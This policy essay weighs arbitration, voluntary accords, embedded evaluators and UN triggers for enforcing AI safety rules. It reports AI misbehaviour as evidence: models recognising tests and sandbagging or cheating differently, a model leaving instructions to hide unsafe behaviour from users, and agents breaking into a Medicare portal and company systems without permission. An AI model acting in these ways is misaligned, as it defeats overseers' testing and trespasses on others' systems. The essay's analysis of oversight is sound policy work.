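Arbitration largely avoids this problem. In an arbitration clause, the two sides agree to take disputes to private judges, usually one or three, and to treat their decision, known as an award, as final. No state would have to sign anything new, because more than 170 states, including the United States and China, have already joined the 1958 New York Convention. Their courts must generally enforce awards made in other member states, and they must send a dispute to arbitration if the parties had agreed in writing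 to arbitrate it.

In the example, the company and the body would each name an arbitrator, and those two would choose a third. The tribunal might order the company to admit the evaluators within ten days and pay $50 million. If the company ignored the award, the body could ask a court to enforce it in any member state where the company had money or property. The court would not retry the case, and Article V of the Convention allows it to refuse enforcement only on limited grounds, such as that the company had no chance to present its case, the tribunal ruled on something outside the agreement, or enforcement would violate the country's public policy.

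Clothing companies have accepted an arrangement like this. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, about 200 brands and retailers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions. It provided for independent inspections of their suppliers' factories and binding arbitration, with awards enforceable under the New York Convention. The unions brought two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, and the brands settled both, one for $2.3 million. No court therefore had to decide whether to enforce an award, but the unions did get money from a company that had joined voluntarily.

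An AI body would face some harder legal questions. The United States and China apply the Convention only to disputes that their own law treats as commercial. An agreement about fees, testing and certificates would probably qualify, though a company's lawyers could argue that an order to pause training is regulation rather than commerce. Courts usually read the public policy exception narrowly, but a hostile home government could change the law to block these awards. The body would then have to look for the company's assets in other countries.

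Courts also find it easier to collect money than to supervise engineering work. To rely less on courts, the body could require each developer to deposit a large sum with a bank when it joins, and the bank would pay any penalty from that deposit once the tribunal ruled. For urgent cases, many arbitration centres can appoint an emergency arbitrator who decides within about two weeks, although national courts differ on whether they must enforce such interim orders.

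None of this helps against the company in the hypothetical case, which has agreed to no arbitration.

### From statements of belief to hosted evaluators

Several frontier developers accepted some form of outside checking in the autumn of 2026, but none gave an outside body the power to order a pause or impose a fine.

| Undertaking | Who checks the developer | What happens on breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
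| White House accord, 29 September | An outside auditor that the company hires | No specified penalty |
| Paris call, 9 November | Independent experts, under a framework still to be written | No specified penalty |
| Anthropic's evaluators, October | METR and others that Anthropic chooses | METR can publish its criticism |
| OpenAI's assessors, November | Four organisations that OpenAI chose | Assessors can publish, within limits |
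| A binding opt-in contract | Evaluators that the international body assigns | An award that national courts can enforce |

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. Its central sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" and then lists four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and a board committee makes sure the problems get fixed. The former CFIUS official objects that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a firmer ending, in which the signers add that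 their companies "are committed to doing this", although they made that commitment to nobody who could enforce it.

The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The audit reports go to the company's own board, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives them. House Speaker Mike Johnson talked of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be. The former CFIUS official finds the accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023. The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI described the outside assessors it announced in November as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

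The Paris call contains more specific promises. Seven companies took part in the meeting, but ten signed the call. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the ten as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. ABC Color reports that developers promised to publish what they know about their models' capabilities and risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build ways to shut them down. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, which could conceivably grow into the kind of body an opt-in scheme needs.

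For now, though, the developers would operate the shutdown mechanisms themselves, and the Paris text names no international authority that could order a shutdown, according to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*. Global News interviewed Florian Martin-Bariteau, director of the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, for *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* He did not object to the text's content but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

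Some companies have let evaluators see far more than either text requires. For a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) sets out the terms. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity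 non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish, according to CNA.

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The agreements it signed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may withhold information from them for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because the information looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It may also ask for redactions to the confidential evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently.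 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the programme as a start, but complains that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the related complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's Slack messages and only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

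These companies have given outside evaluators access without a law or treaty requiring it. But the evaluators' main leverage is publicity, and they would have little recourse if a company let the arrangement lapse.

### Why advocates would start with consent

The legal process is short. Once a few states had founded the body, it could sign its first contract with a single willing developer, without a US Senate vote, ratification by China or a UN Security Council resolution.

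An opt-in system would still need some tolerance from the developer's home government. An order like the US government's June ban on foreign users of Anthropic's newest models could stop a body's foreign evaluators from testing a model, even if they had a contractual right to do so. But tolerating such a system is a smaller step for a government than signing a treaty. The White House has rejected a global regulator but endorsed independent external audits, and an American developer could argue that it was simply choosing a foreign auditor.

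Consent also gives access to evidence that other governments can hardly get from outside. UA.News reports that while OpenAI was training a model named GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Satellite images and customs records could not have shown this, because the evidence was in the company's training data. OpenAI published the finding itself. Apollo will be able to look for similar behaviour directly, because it can question partly trained versions of a model and read the reasoning and rewards from training runs.

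Much of the relevant expertise is in companies too. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) cites a Stanford count showing that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models of 2022. He argues that AI is shifting economic power, and increasingly political power, away from governments. If he is right, a body that deals directly with developers has an advantage over one that must send every question through a foreign ministry. But the same shift also lets developers bargain hard over what they sign.

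Timing matters because the standards are still unsettled. According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing a self-regulatory Standards Authority for Frontier AI since July and plan to launch it by early 2027. If governments spend those months negotiating a treaty, the industry's own rules may become the ones that insurers ask for and legislatures copy. An international body with only two or three member companies could offer a competing model, with working definitions of an incident and of adequate access. Later members would find it easier to accept those definitions than to negotiate new ones. The White House accord leaves open the possibility that its steps might one day become law.

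### Who would write the rules

Critics reply that early members would set the standard to suit themselves. Görgen points out that OpenAI, one of the developers planning to define incident reporting, left the Australian intrusion off a list of incidents it published with its own reporting protocol. Anthropic and OpenAI also sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. At the G7 summit in June, Altman said that AI safety should not be left to technology companies (Newsday, 2026), but Görgen writes that he later told employees the labs would have to create the standards body without the government.

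The danger is greatest if each developer negotiates its own terms. The body could instead offer every company the same contract, as the Bangladesh accord did with clothing brands. States would write the rules and consult developers, but give them no vote. The rules would have to change with the technology, so the contract should make clear that the company accepts later versions that the states adopt by an agreed procedure. Otherwise the company could argue in court that the tribunal had gone beyond what the company agreed to, which is one of the grounds for refusing to enforce an award.

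The companies should not choose their own evaluators either. The body could assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a common fund, so that an evaluator who published an embarrassing finding would not lose a client. A developer could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest, but it could not pick the replacement. Redactions are more difficult, because the information a company most wants to protect may be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. The company could propose a redaction, and a reviewer at the body who has read the full report under a duty of secrecy could decide whether to allow it.

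In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which one. Regulators might compete by being lenient, so governments would have to check their results and withdraw licences from regulators that fall short. An international body could supervise the regulators instead, if states gave it the power.

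All these safeguards take choices away from the company and so make it less willing to sign the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic bargained hard over much milder terms with evaluators they had picked themselves.

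## Whether a trigger can work in time

A company can avoid an opt-in contract by declining to sign it. A trigger removes that option, but it works only if governments agree that someone has crossed the threshold, and have strong enough evidence to defend that finding, before the training run ends.

### Votes and vetoes

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, Security Council decisions on anything beyond procedure need nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block them by voting against, though not by abstaining. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. The United States could therefore veto a resolution to halt a training run at OpenAI, and China could veto one against DeepSeek, even if the other fourteen members voted in favour.

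So nobody can use a trigger placed in the Council against an American or Chinese developer unless the developer's own government lets the resolution through. A government willing to do that could stop the company faster under its own law. The Council would matter more for a developer in another country, like the one in the hypothetical case, if none of the five permanent members protected that country.

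Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but they can't be vetoed. The Council can therefore put a dangerous model on its agenda and hear evidence even if Washington or Beijing objects. That would be the kind of meeting the September leaders called for, but either government could still veto a substantive decision.

A veto can also end an investigation. From 2015, a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigated who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in late 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states bypassed the Security Council by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation assign blame itself. The vote was enough because OPCW rules require two thirds of the votes cast and give no state a veto. The OPCW's investigators later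 blamed the Syrian air force, and the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews this case, among others, for lessons about AI.

A separate AI council that decided by qualified majority could adopt a finding over a great power's objection in the same way. But the finding would bind only the states that had joined, and the OPCW's members could recommend sanctions on Syria but not order them. MIRI dropped its own majority-vote council in favour of a veto for the United States and China.

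States can also reverse the vote, so that action goes ahead unless a majority stops it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has twelve hours to call it off by a three-quarters vote of all its members. In the convention's first 25 years, no member asked for one of these inspections. Governments seem to have been reluctant to accuse one another, even though the rule made an inspection very hard to block.

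### Snapback in the Iran nuclear deal

Snapback is a reversed vote inside the Security Council itself, under which penalties return unless a vote stops them. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In return, the Council agreed in Resolution 2231 to lift its sanctions. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto any later attempt to restore them, so the negotiators had the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted instead of whether to restore them.

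Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution that kept the sanctions off. If it didn't, the old sanctions applied again. A permanent member could still use its veto, but only to bring the sanctions back.

The United States was the first to try this, in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that it could not use the deal's mechanism because it had left the deal in 2018. The UN continued to treat the sanctions as lifted.

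Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions off failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, Russia and China asked for six more months and lost by the same count. The sanctions returned on 28 September, about three weeks before the snapback option expired. Russia and China called their return legally void and declined to recognise it.

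The snapback procedure took the planned 30 days, but the European governments waited six years to start it after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019, largely because they hoped to save the deal. By then, Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's enrichment sites. Snapback prevents a hostile veto from causing delay, but it still depends on the willingness of the states entitled to start it.

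Snapback also requires penalties that already exist. The Council adopted four rounds of sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, with Russia and China voting for all of them, but it has adopted none on AI developers. Washington and Beijing would have to vote for penalties in advance, knowing that others might later use them against their own companies. A group of states could more easily attach snapback to something it already controls. For example, it might license chip exports on terms that let a licence lapse 30 days after a complaint unless a majority voted to keep it.

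### From suspicion to sanctions

Without snapback, a case has to go from inspectors to the Security Council. The IAEA's inspectors report to a Board of Governors with 35 members, and Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of those seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. If the Board thinks a state has broken its obligations, it can report that state to the Council, and no Board member has a veto over that decision.

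| Case | First serious suspicion | Report to the Council | First UN nuclear sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea, first report | Mid-1992 | April 1993 | None followed |
| North Korea, second report | October 2002 | February 2003 | October 2006 |
| Iran | August 2002 | February 2006 | December 2006 |

In 1992 the agency's inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. Within a year the Board reported the country to the Council, which called on it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. Ten years later the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Board reported it again. The Council passed no resolution on the matter for more than three years. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear bomb, and the Council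 imposed sanctions five days later.

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret facilities in August 2002. This time most of the delay came before the referral. The Board waited three and a half years before voting 27 to 3 to report Iran. The wait was partly useful, because Iran suspended enrichment for much of it while Britain, France and Germany negotiated.

Both countries therefore faced sanctions about four years after the suspicion that led to them. The agency's technical work took up some of that time, but most of it went to diplomacy and disagreement among the permanent members. When nobody disputes the facts and all five members are alarmed, the Council can act within five days, as it did in October 2006. This is only mildly encouraging for an AI trigger, because the AI equivalent of a nuclear test might be the catastrophe the trigger is meant to prevent.

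AI also leaves less time to act. MIRI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall more than a hundredfold over the four years and four months of the Iranian case. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train when somebody first raised the alarm would take less than 10²⁴ by the time sanctions arrived. The rate may not hold for that long, but even a much slower one would put the same model within reach of many more developers.

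### How often an alarm would be right

Faster decisions mean acting on weaker evidence, and dangerous projects may be rare enough that even a good test mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 projects a year are large enough to test and one of them is dangerous. The test catches 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

On average, the test produces 0.9 correct alarms and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 false alarms a year, so about 27% of alarms are correct (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 2.45)). A council that sanctioned every flagged developer would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

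A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's, so that when one is wrong, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of catching the real case | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test | 90% | 2.45 | 27% |
| Two independent tests, both positive | 81% | 0.12 | 87% |
| Two independent tests, at least one positive | 99% | 4.78 | 17% |

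If both tests must be positive, the council raises a false alarm only about once in eight years, but it misses the real case 19% of the time, up from 10%. If a single positive result is enough, it misses almost nothing but flags nearly five harmless projects every year. The parties could use both rules, sending inspectors after one positive result and saving sanctions for cases where both are positive.

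The results also depend heavily on how many of the projects are actually over the line. If ten of the 50 were, a single positive result would be right 82% of the time. States could lower the line so that more projects cross it, but then crossing it would be weaker evidence of danger.

### Tests that the model can recognise

Two tests for the same ability are unlikely to be independent. They may use similar questions, and both may count fluent answers about biology as real help with a weapon. Suppose that when the first test wrongly flags a harmless model, the second also flags it half the time, instead of 5% of the time. The two tests together would then raise 1.2 false alarms a year, and only about 40% of alarms would be correct, rather than 87%.

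A model that can tell when it is being tested creates a worse problem, because it could fool both tests for the same reason. O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that deliberately underperform on capability tests (sandbagging) or act more cooperatively than they otherwise would. If a model over the threshold had a 50% chance of recognising both tests and hiding what it could do, the two tests would catch it about 40% of the time, compared with 81% if they were independent, and a third test of the same sort wouldn't help.

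Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, ran alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can suspect a test without behaving differently, so the figure doesn't measure how often it cheated. But testers can't assume that such suspicion is rare.

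Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little indication of which way those choices went or how much difference they made. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave a related model, Fable 5.2, a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls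 it very tentative.

OpenAI found an effect in the opposite direction. It compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real use. In 57% to 84% of test cases, and 5% to 24% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives a likely reason. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly what the test was for, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

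Test awareness can therefore produce false alarms as well as false reassurance, and a council looking at one bad score might not know which way to correct it. The tests are still informative: OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better in OpenAI's test also tended to do better in real use. But a trigger's second piece of evidence should be of a different kind from the first. A whistleblower's account or a record of what the model did in real use can also be wrong, but probably not because the model recognised a test.

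### The breach of the Medicare portal

Governments can act on an incident threshold only once they hear of the incident. Australia's government took three months to hear that an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI was running an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare portal and got in. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed the address for public tip-offs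 at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

OpenAI took about 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in the government, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after that. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". But Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

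A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the 29 days to three, but the whole delay would still have been 66 days. The nine days at the end are the easiest to remove, since a government can staff a contact point around the clock. The 54 days at the start are much harder to remove, because OpenAI could not report something it hadn't noticed. To notice sooner, a developer has to watch its agents while they work, and this may be getting more difficult. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

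The breach did little damage. The agent read program files and aggregate statistics and left a small test file on the server, and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. No sensible trigger would have gone off. But nothing in the timeline suggests that a more dangerous intrusion would have become known sooner, and OpenAI is not the only company to have disclosed an intrusion late. Mynavi News reports that Google acknowledged on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May.

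### Inspection and secrecy

Governments would learn more, and sooner, if they had inspectors or monitoring equipment in the data centres. But the developer and its government would then have to let foreigners see some of their most valuable secrets.

An article in War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, compares this with the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side needed the right to inspect on site. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections gave reassurance but also opportunities to spy, and no technical calculation could settle how many were enough. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required inspectors.

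The article draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to verify that a state is complying can also show a rival where to attack. The problem is smaller for missile silos, which are large, fixed and single-purpose, but severe for biology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected a verification scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect commercial secrets.

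AI data centres fall somewhere between silos and fermenters. They are big and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, researchers, spies and soldiers. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector may ask how many chips there are, how they connect and how busy they have been. The answers also reveal how quickly the country could put its computing power to military use and where the bottlenecks are. An analyst could infer the timing of a laboratory's experiments even from summary figures by combining them with satellite images and hiring records, and AI makes such analysis easier.

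How much access states will grant depends on what they expect from the AI race. If the United States and China both think a lead of a few months won't last, each gains from knowing what the other is doing. If the leader thinks its advantage could become permanent, it has little reason to let anyone watch. A state can also withdraw access later, as Russia did in 2022 when it stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty. The United States could then no longer check Russian warheads on site.

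Engineers hope to loosen this trade-off by checking one narrow claim at a time. One example in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* is the claim that certain chips are only running finished models, not training new ones. An outsider would confirm the claim without seeing the model's weights, the training data or the customers' data. Amodo, a hardware company that stands to gain if the idea is adopted, is building a pilot on a single rack of chips, in which a verifier repeats some of the computation to see whether it matches what the data centre declared.

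Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most verification methods needed years of research before anyone could rely on them against a determined state. They added that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras straight away, but if a government refused to let them in, verification would have to wait until cryptographic methods were ready.

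### Interim measures and compute thresholds

Advocates of a trigger have two main replies to this. One is to take some mild, temporary steps automatically, before any vote. Suppose the parties agree that a single positive test, or a gap in a data centre's records, stops the training run in question and holds up new chip deliveries to the developer. These measures lapse after 21 days unless a majority confirms them, and they end early if the developer admits inspectors who then find nothing.

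In the illustrative example, one test wrongly flags 2.45 projects a year. If each loses 21 days of training, the total is about 51 days a year, or roughly one day per project averaged over all the harmless projects. Governments might well accept that, but full sanctions on two or three innocent companies a year would probably wreck the agreement. The measure also means the parties don't have to settle beforehand how much a developer must reveal, because the developer can keep its secrets and wait out the three weeks, or resume work sooner by disclosing more.

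A rival government might make complaints just to slow a competitor down. The parties could reduce this risk by tying the measure to a test result or a missing record, which no single government controls, and leaving accusations to the slower procedure. They can do less about a host government that disobeys. That government has to stop the run itself, and it can refuse when the time comes, whatever it promised in the treaty, much as Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions that returned automatically in 2025.

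The other reply is to use compute as the threshold, because it accumulates during training. A run on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of their theoretical speed, a realistic rate, passes 10²⁵ FLOP on its third day and 10²⁶ on about its twenty-ninth. If the threshold is 10²⁵ and the model is meant to use 10²⁶, the parties have almost four weeks to act before training ends. A 30-day snapback period that began on the third day would end a few days too late. An automatic pause would take effect in time, and if developers had to declare large runs in advance, the parties could decide before training began.

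Compute also makes the facts easier to prove. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have been doing. Verifiers check the entries, and the operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The council would have to decide whether the number of unexplained chip-hours was too high, instead of whether a model was hiding its abilities.

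A high count doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, so it is a better reason for a pause and an inspection than for sanctions. Developers can also evade the count. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could spread one large run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, which would force inspectors to watch fairly small data centres too.

The register also has to exist, but in the hypothetical case the host government has joined nothing, so the other states could only estimate the company's compute from outside. They might get the estimate roughly right, but their interim measure could still hold back only the chips the company had not yet received. The company could go on training the model with the chips it already owned.

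## Whether developers would join and stay

An inspector with a contract can see how a company is using its chips, whereas foreign governments can only count the chips from outside. But the company has to sign the contract first, and if a tribunal later rules against the company, it has to decide whether to obey or leave.

### Joining and complying

A simple model with illustrative numbers gives a rough idea of how large the penalty for breaking the rules should be. Suppose staying out is worth 0 to a developer and membership is worth b = 10 a year, because governments and customers favour certified companies. Following the rules costs k = 4. A company that secretly breaks them saves the 4 and gains another g = 5, perhaps by finishing a model sooner. Each year the body penalises a cheat with probability p = 0.5 and mistakenly penalises an honest member with probability q = 0.05.

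If the penalty is F, an honest member can expect b − k − qF a year, and a member that cheats can expect b + g − pF.

| Penalty F | Honest member | Secret cheat | Non-member | Company's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 0 | Join and cheat |
| 50 | 3.5 | −10 | 0 | Join and comply |
| 150 | −1.5 | −60 | 0 | Stay out |

A developer does better by complying than by cheating if the penalty F is above (g + k)/(p − q) = 9/0.45 = 20, and better by joining and complying than by staying out if F is below (b − k)/q = 6/0.05 = 120. Any penalty between 20 and 120 therefore gives developers a reason both to join and to comply. A harsher penalty drives away honest developers, because the body might penalize them by mistake.

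If the body catches only one cheat in ten (p = 0.1), the penalty needed to deter cheating rises to 9/0.05 = 180. Honest companies won't join if the penalty is above 120, so no penalty meets both conditions. With these numbers, the body has to catch cheats more than 12.5% of the time, or two and a half times as often as it punishes honest members. Below that rate, changing the penalty won't help, so the body has to improve its inspections or punish fewer honest members by mistake.

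How often the body would detect a violation depends on the rule. A developer can hardly hide that it released a model without the agreed tests. It can more easily hide an incident, and may itself take weeks to notice one, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach.

Companies worry about how large a penalty could be. In May 2013 the American clothing retailer Gap was refusing to sign the Bangladesh Accord, the factory safety agreement that followed the Rana Plaza collapse. FDRA's *Legal Experts Debate U.S. Retailers’ Risks of Signing Bangladesh Accord* reports that Gap's chief executive, Glenn Murphy, told shareholders the legal risk might be greater in the United States than in Europe and objected to "unlimited legal liability". If Murphy had been right about the Accord, no honest company should have joined, because even a tiny chance of a mistaken ruling is too costly when the penalty has no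 limit. An AI body could address this objection by writing a maximum fine into the contract.

### Leaving after a ruling

So far we have assumed that a company pays whatever the tribunal orders. But a company that is free to leave will pay no more than its remaining membership is worth. Ignoring discounting and wrongful penalties, honest membership is worth b − k = 6 a year. With three years left, membership is worth 18, so the company would leave rather than pay a penalty of 20. With five years left, it is worth 30, so the company would pay and stay.

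Penalties become less credible as a fixed term runs down. Under a five-year contract with no renewal, a penalty of 20 is credible for only the first 20 months. After that, the company could cheat, lose the case and leave. A contract that renews automatically reduces this problem, because members can usually expect several more years of benefits.

Gap proposed making expulsion the only penalty, in most cases, for disobeying an arbitration order. In *Wal-Mart, Gap skirt the issue* (Los Angeles Times, 2013), the law professors James Brudney and Catherine Fisk objected that this would in effect release a company from its obligations. In the model, they are right whenever obeying would cost the company more than the remaining benefits of membership. Expulsion could still work against a company that expected many profitable years as a member, but it would be weakest in the most serious cases, where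 obeying costs the most.

Exit rules can stop a company from escaping a case by resigning, but someone has to enforce them. For fines, a bond paid on joining is simpler, provided the company can't withdraw it while a case is open. With three years of membership left, worth 18 to the company, a bond of 2 would make up the difference from a penalty of 20. Near the end of a fixed term, the bond would have to cover almost the whole penalty. The main cost to an honest company is lost interest, which at 5% on a bond of 20 is 1 a year, out of an annual surplus of 6.

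A bond doesn't help much if the gain from cheating is very large. If a company expects to gain 100 from a forbidden training run, the penalty would have to exceed 104/0.45, or about 231, and no honest company would join on those terms. Someone has to be able to stop a run like that, usually the government of the country where the company trains its models. That government could pass a law making the body's orders binding on any developer that had signed, until the case was over, even if the developer resigned in the meantime. Developers would still be free not to join.

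### Why clothing brands signed

Campaigners had tried to get clothing companies to sign a binding agreement before Rana Plaza. It needed four companies to take effect and had only two, PVH of the United States and Tchibo of Germany. More than 180 companies signed its successor. In *After Rana Plaza*, Reinecke and Donaghey (2015) used 29 interviews with people involved to explain how this happened.

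The collapse gave unions and campaign groups leverage. They set a deadline of 15 May 2013, three weeks after the disaster, and refused to accept a weaker text. The Workers Rights Consortium, a labour rights group, gathered evidence of which brands had bought clothes made in the building, so those brands couldn't deny it. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, signed on the day of the deadline, and Inditex, which owns Zara, followed. Both companies already had agreements with global union federations. H&M also knew that the Clean Clothes Campaign was preparing a large campaign against it.

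Other companies held out longer. The British retailer River Island signed after about 17,000 customers petitioned it, and Edinburgh Woollen Mill signed a few days before a planned protest outside its shops. Topshop threatened to walk away if campaigners attacked it in public, and signed shortly after they withdrew a petition. The unions could negotiate with a company in private because it knew that campaigners might criticize it publicly.

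Most of these companies seem to have signed because the pressure meant that staying out would have hurt them. In the model, staying out is worth 0. If customers and employees punish a company for refusing, that value falls below 0, and the company may join even if it gains very little from membership.

Signing was also fairly cheap. Brands paid up to $500,000 a year each to run the scheme and had to help make repairs affordable for their suppliers, but they could keep selling clothes. A frontier developer that accepted an order to pause could lose far more, so campaigns of the same size might not persuade it to join.

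According to *The Unique Political and Economic Opportunities for Negotiating the Bangladesh Accord*, the accord's success also depended on three conditions that are unlikely to coincide again soon: buyers saw Bangladesh as the next China, international unions had worked on safety there for almost a decade, and two record disasters happened within six months. A severe AI accident might create similar pressure, but only after the harm was done. The unions could move quickly because a draft agreement already existed, and an AI body could likewise prepare one in advance.

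### What happened to brands that broke the agreement

The unions filed their first arbitration claim in July 2016 and a second, against another brand, in October. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear both cases and ordered that the brands' names stay secret, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018.

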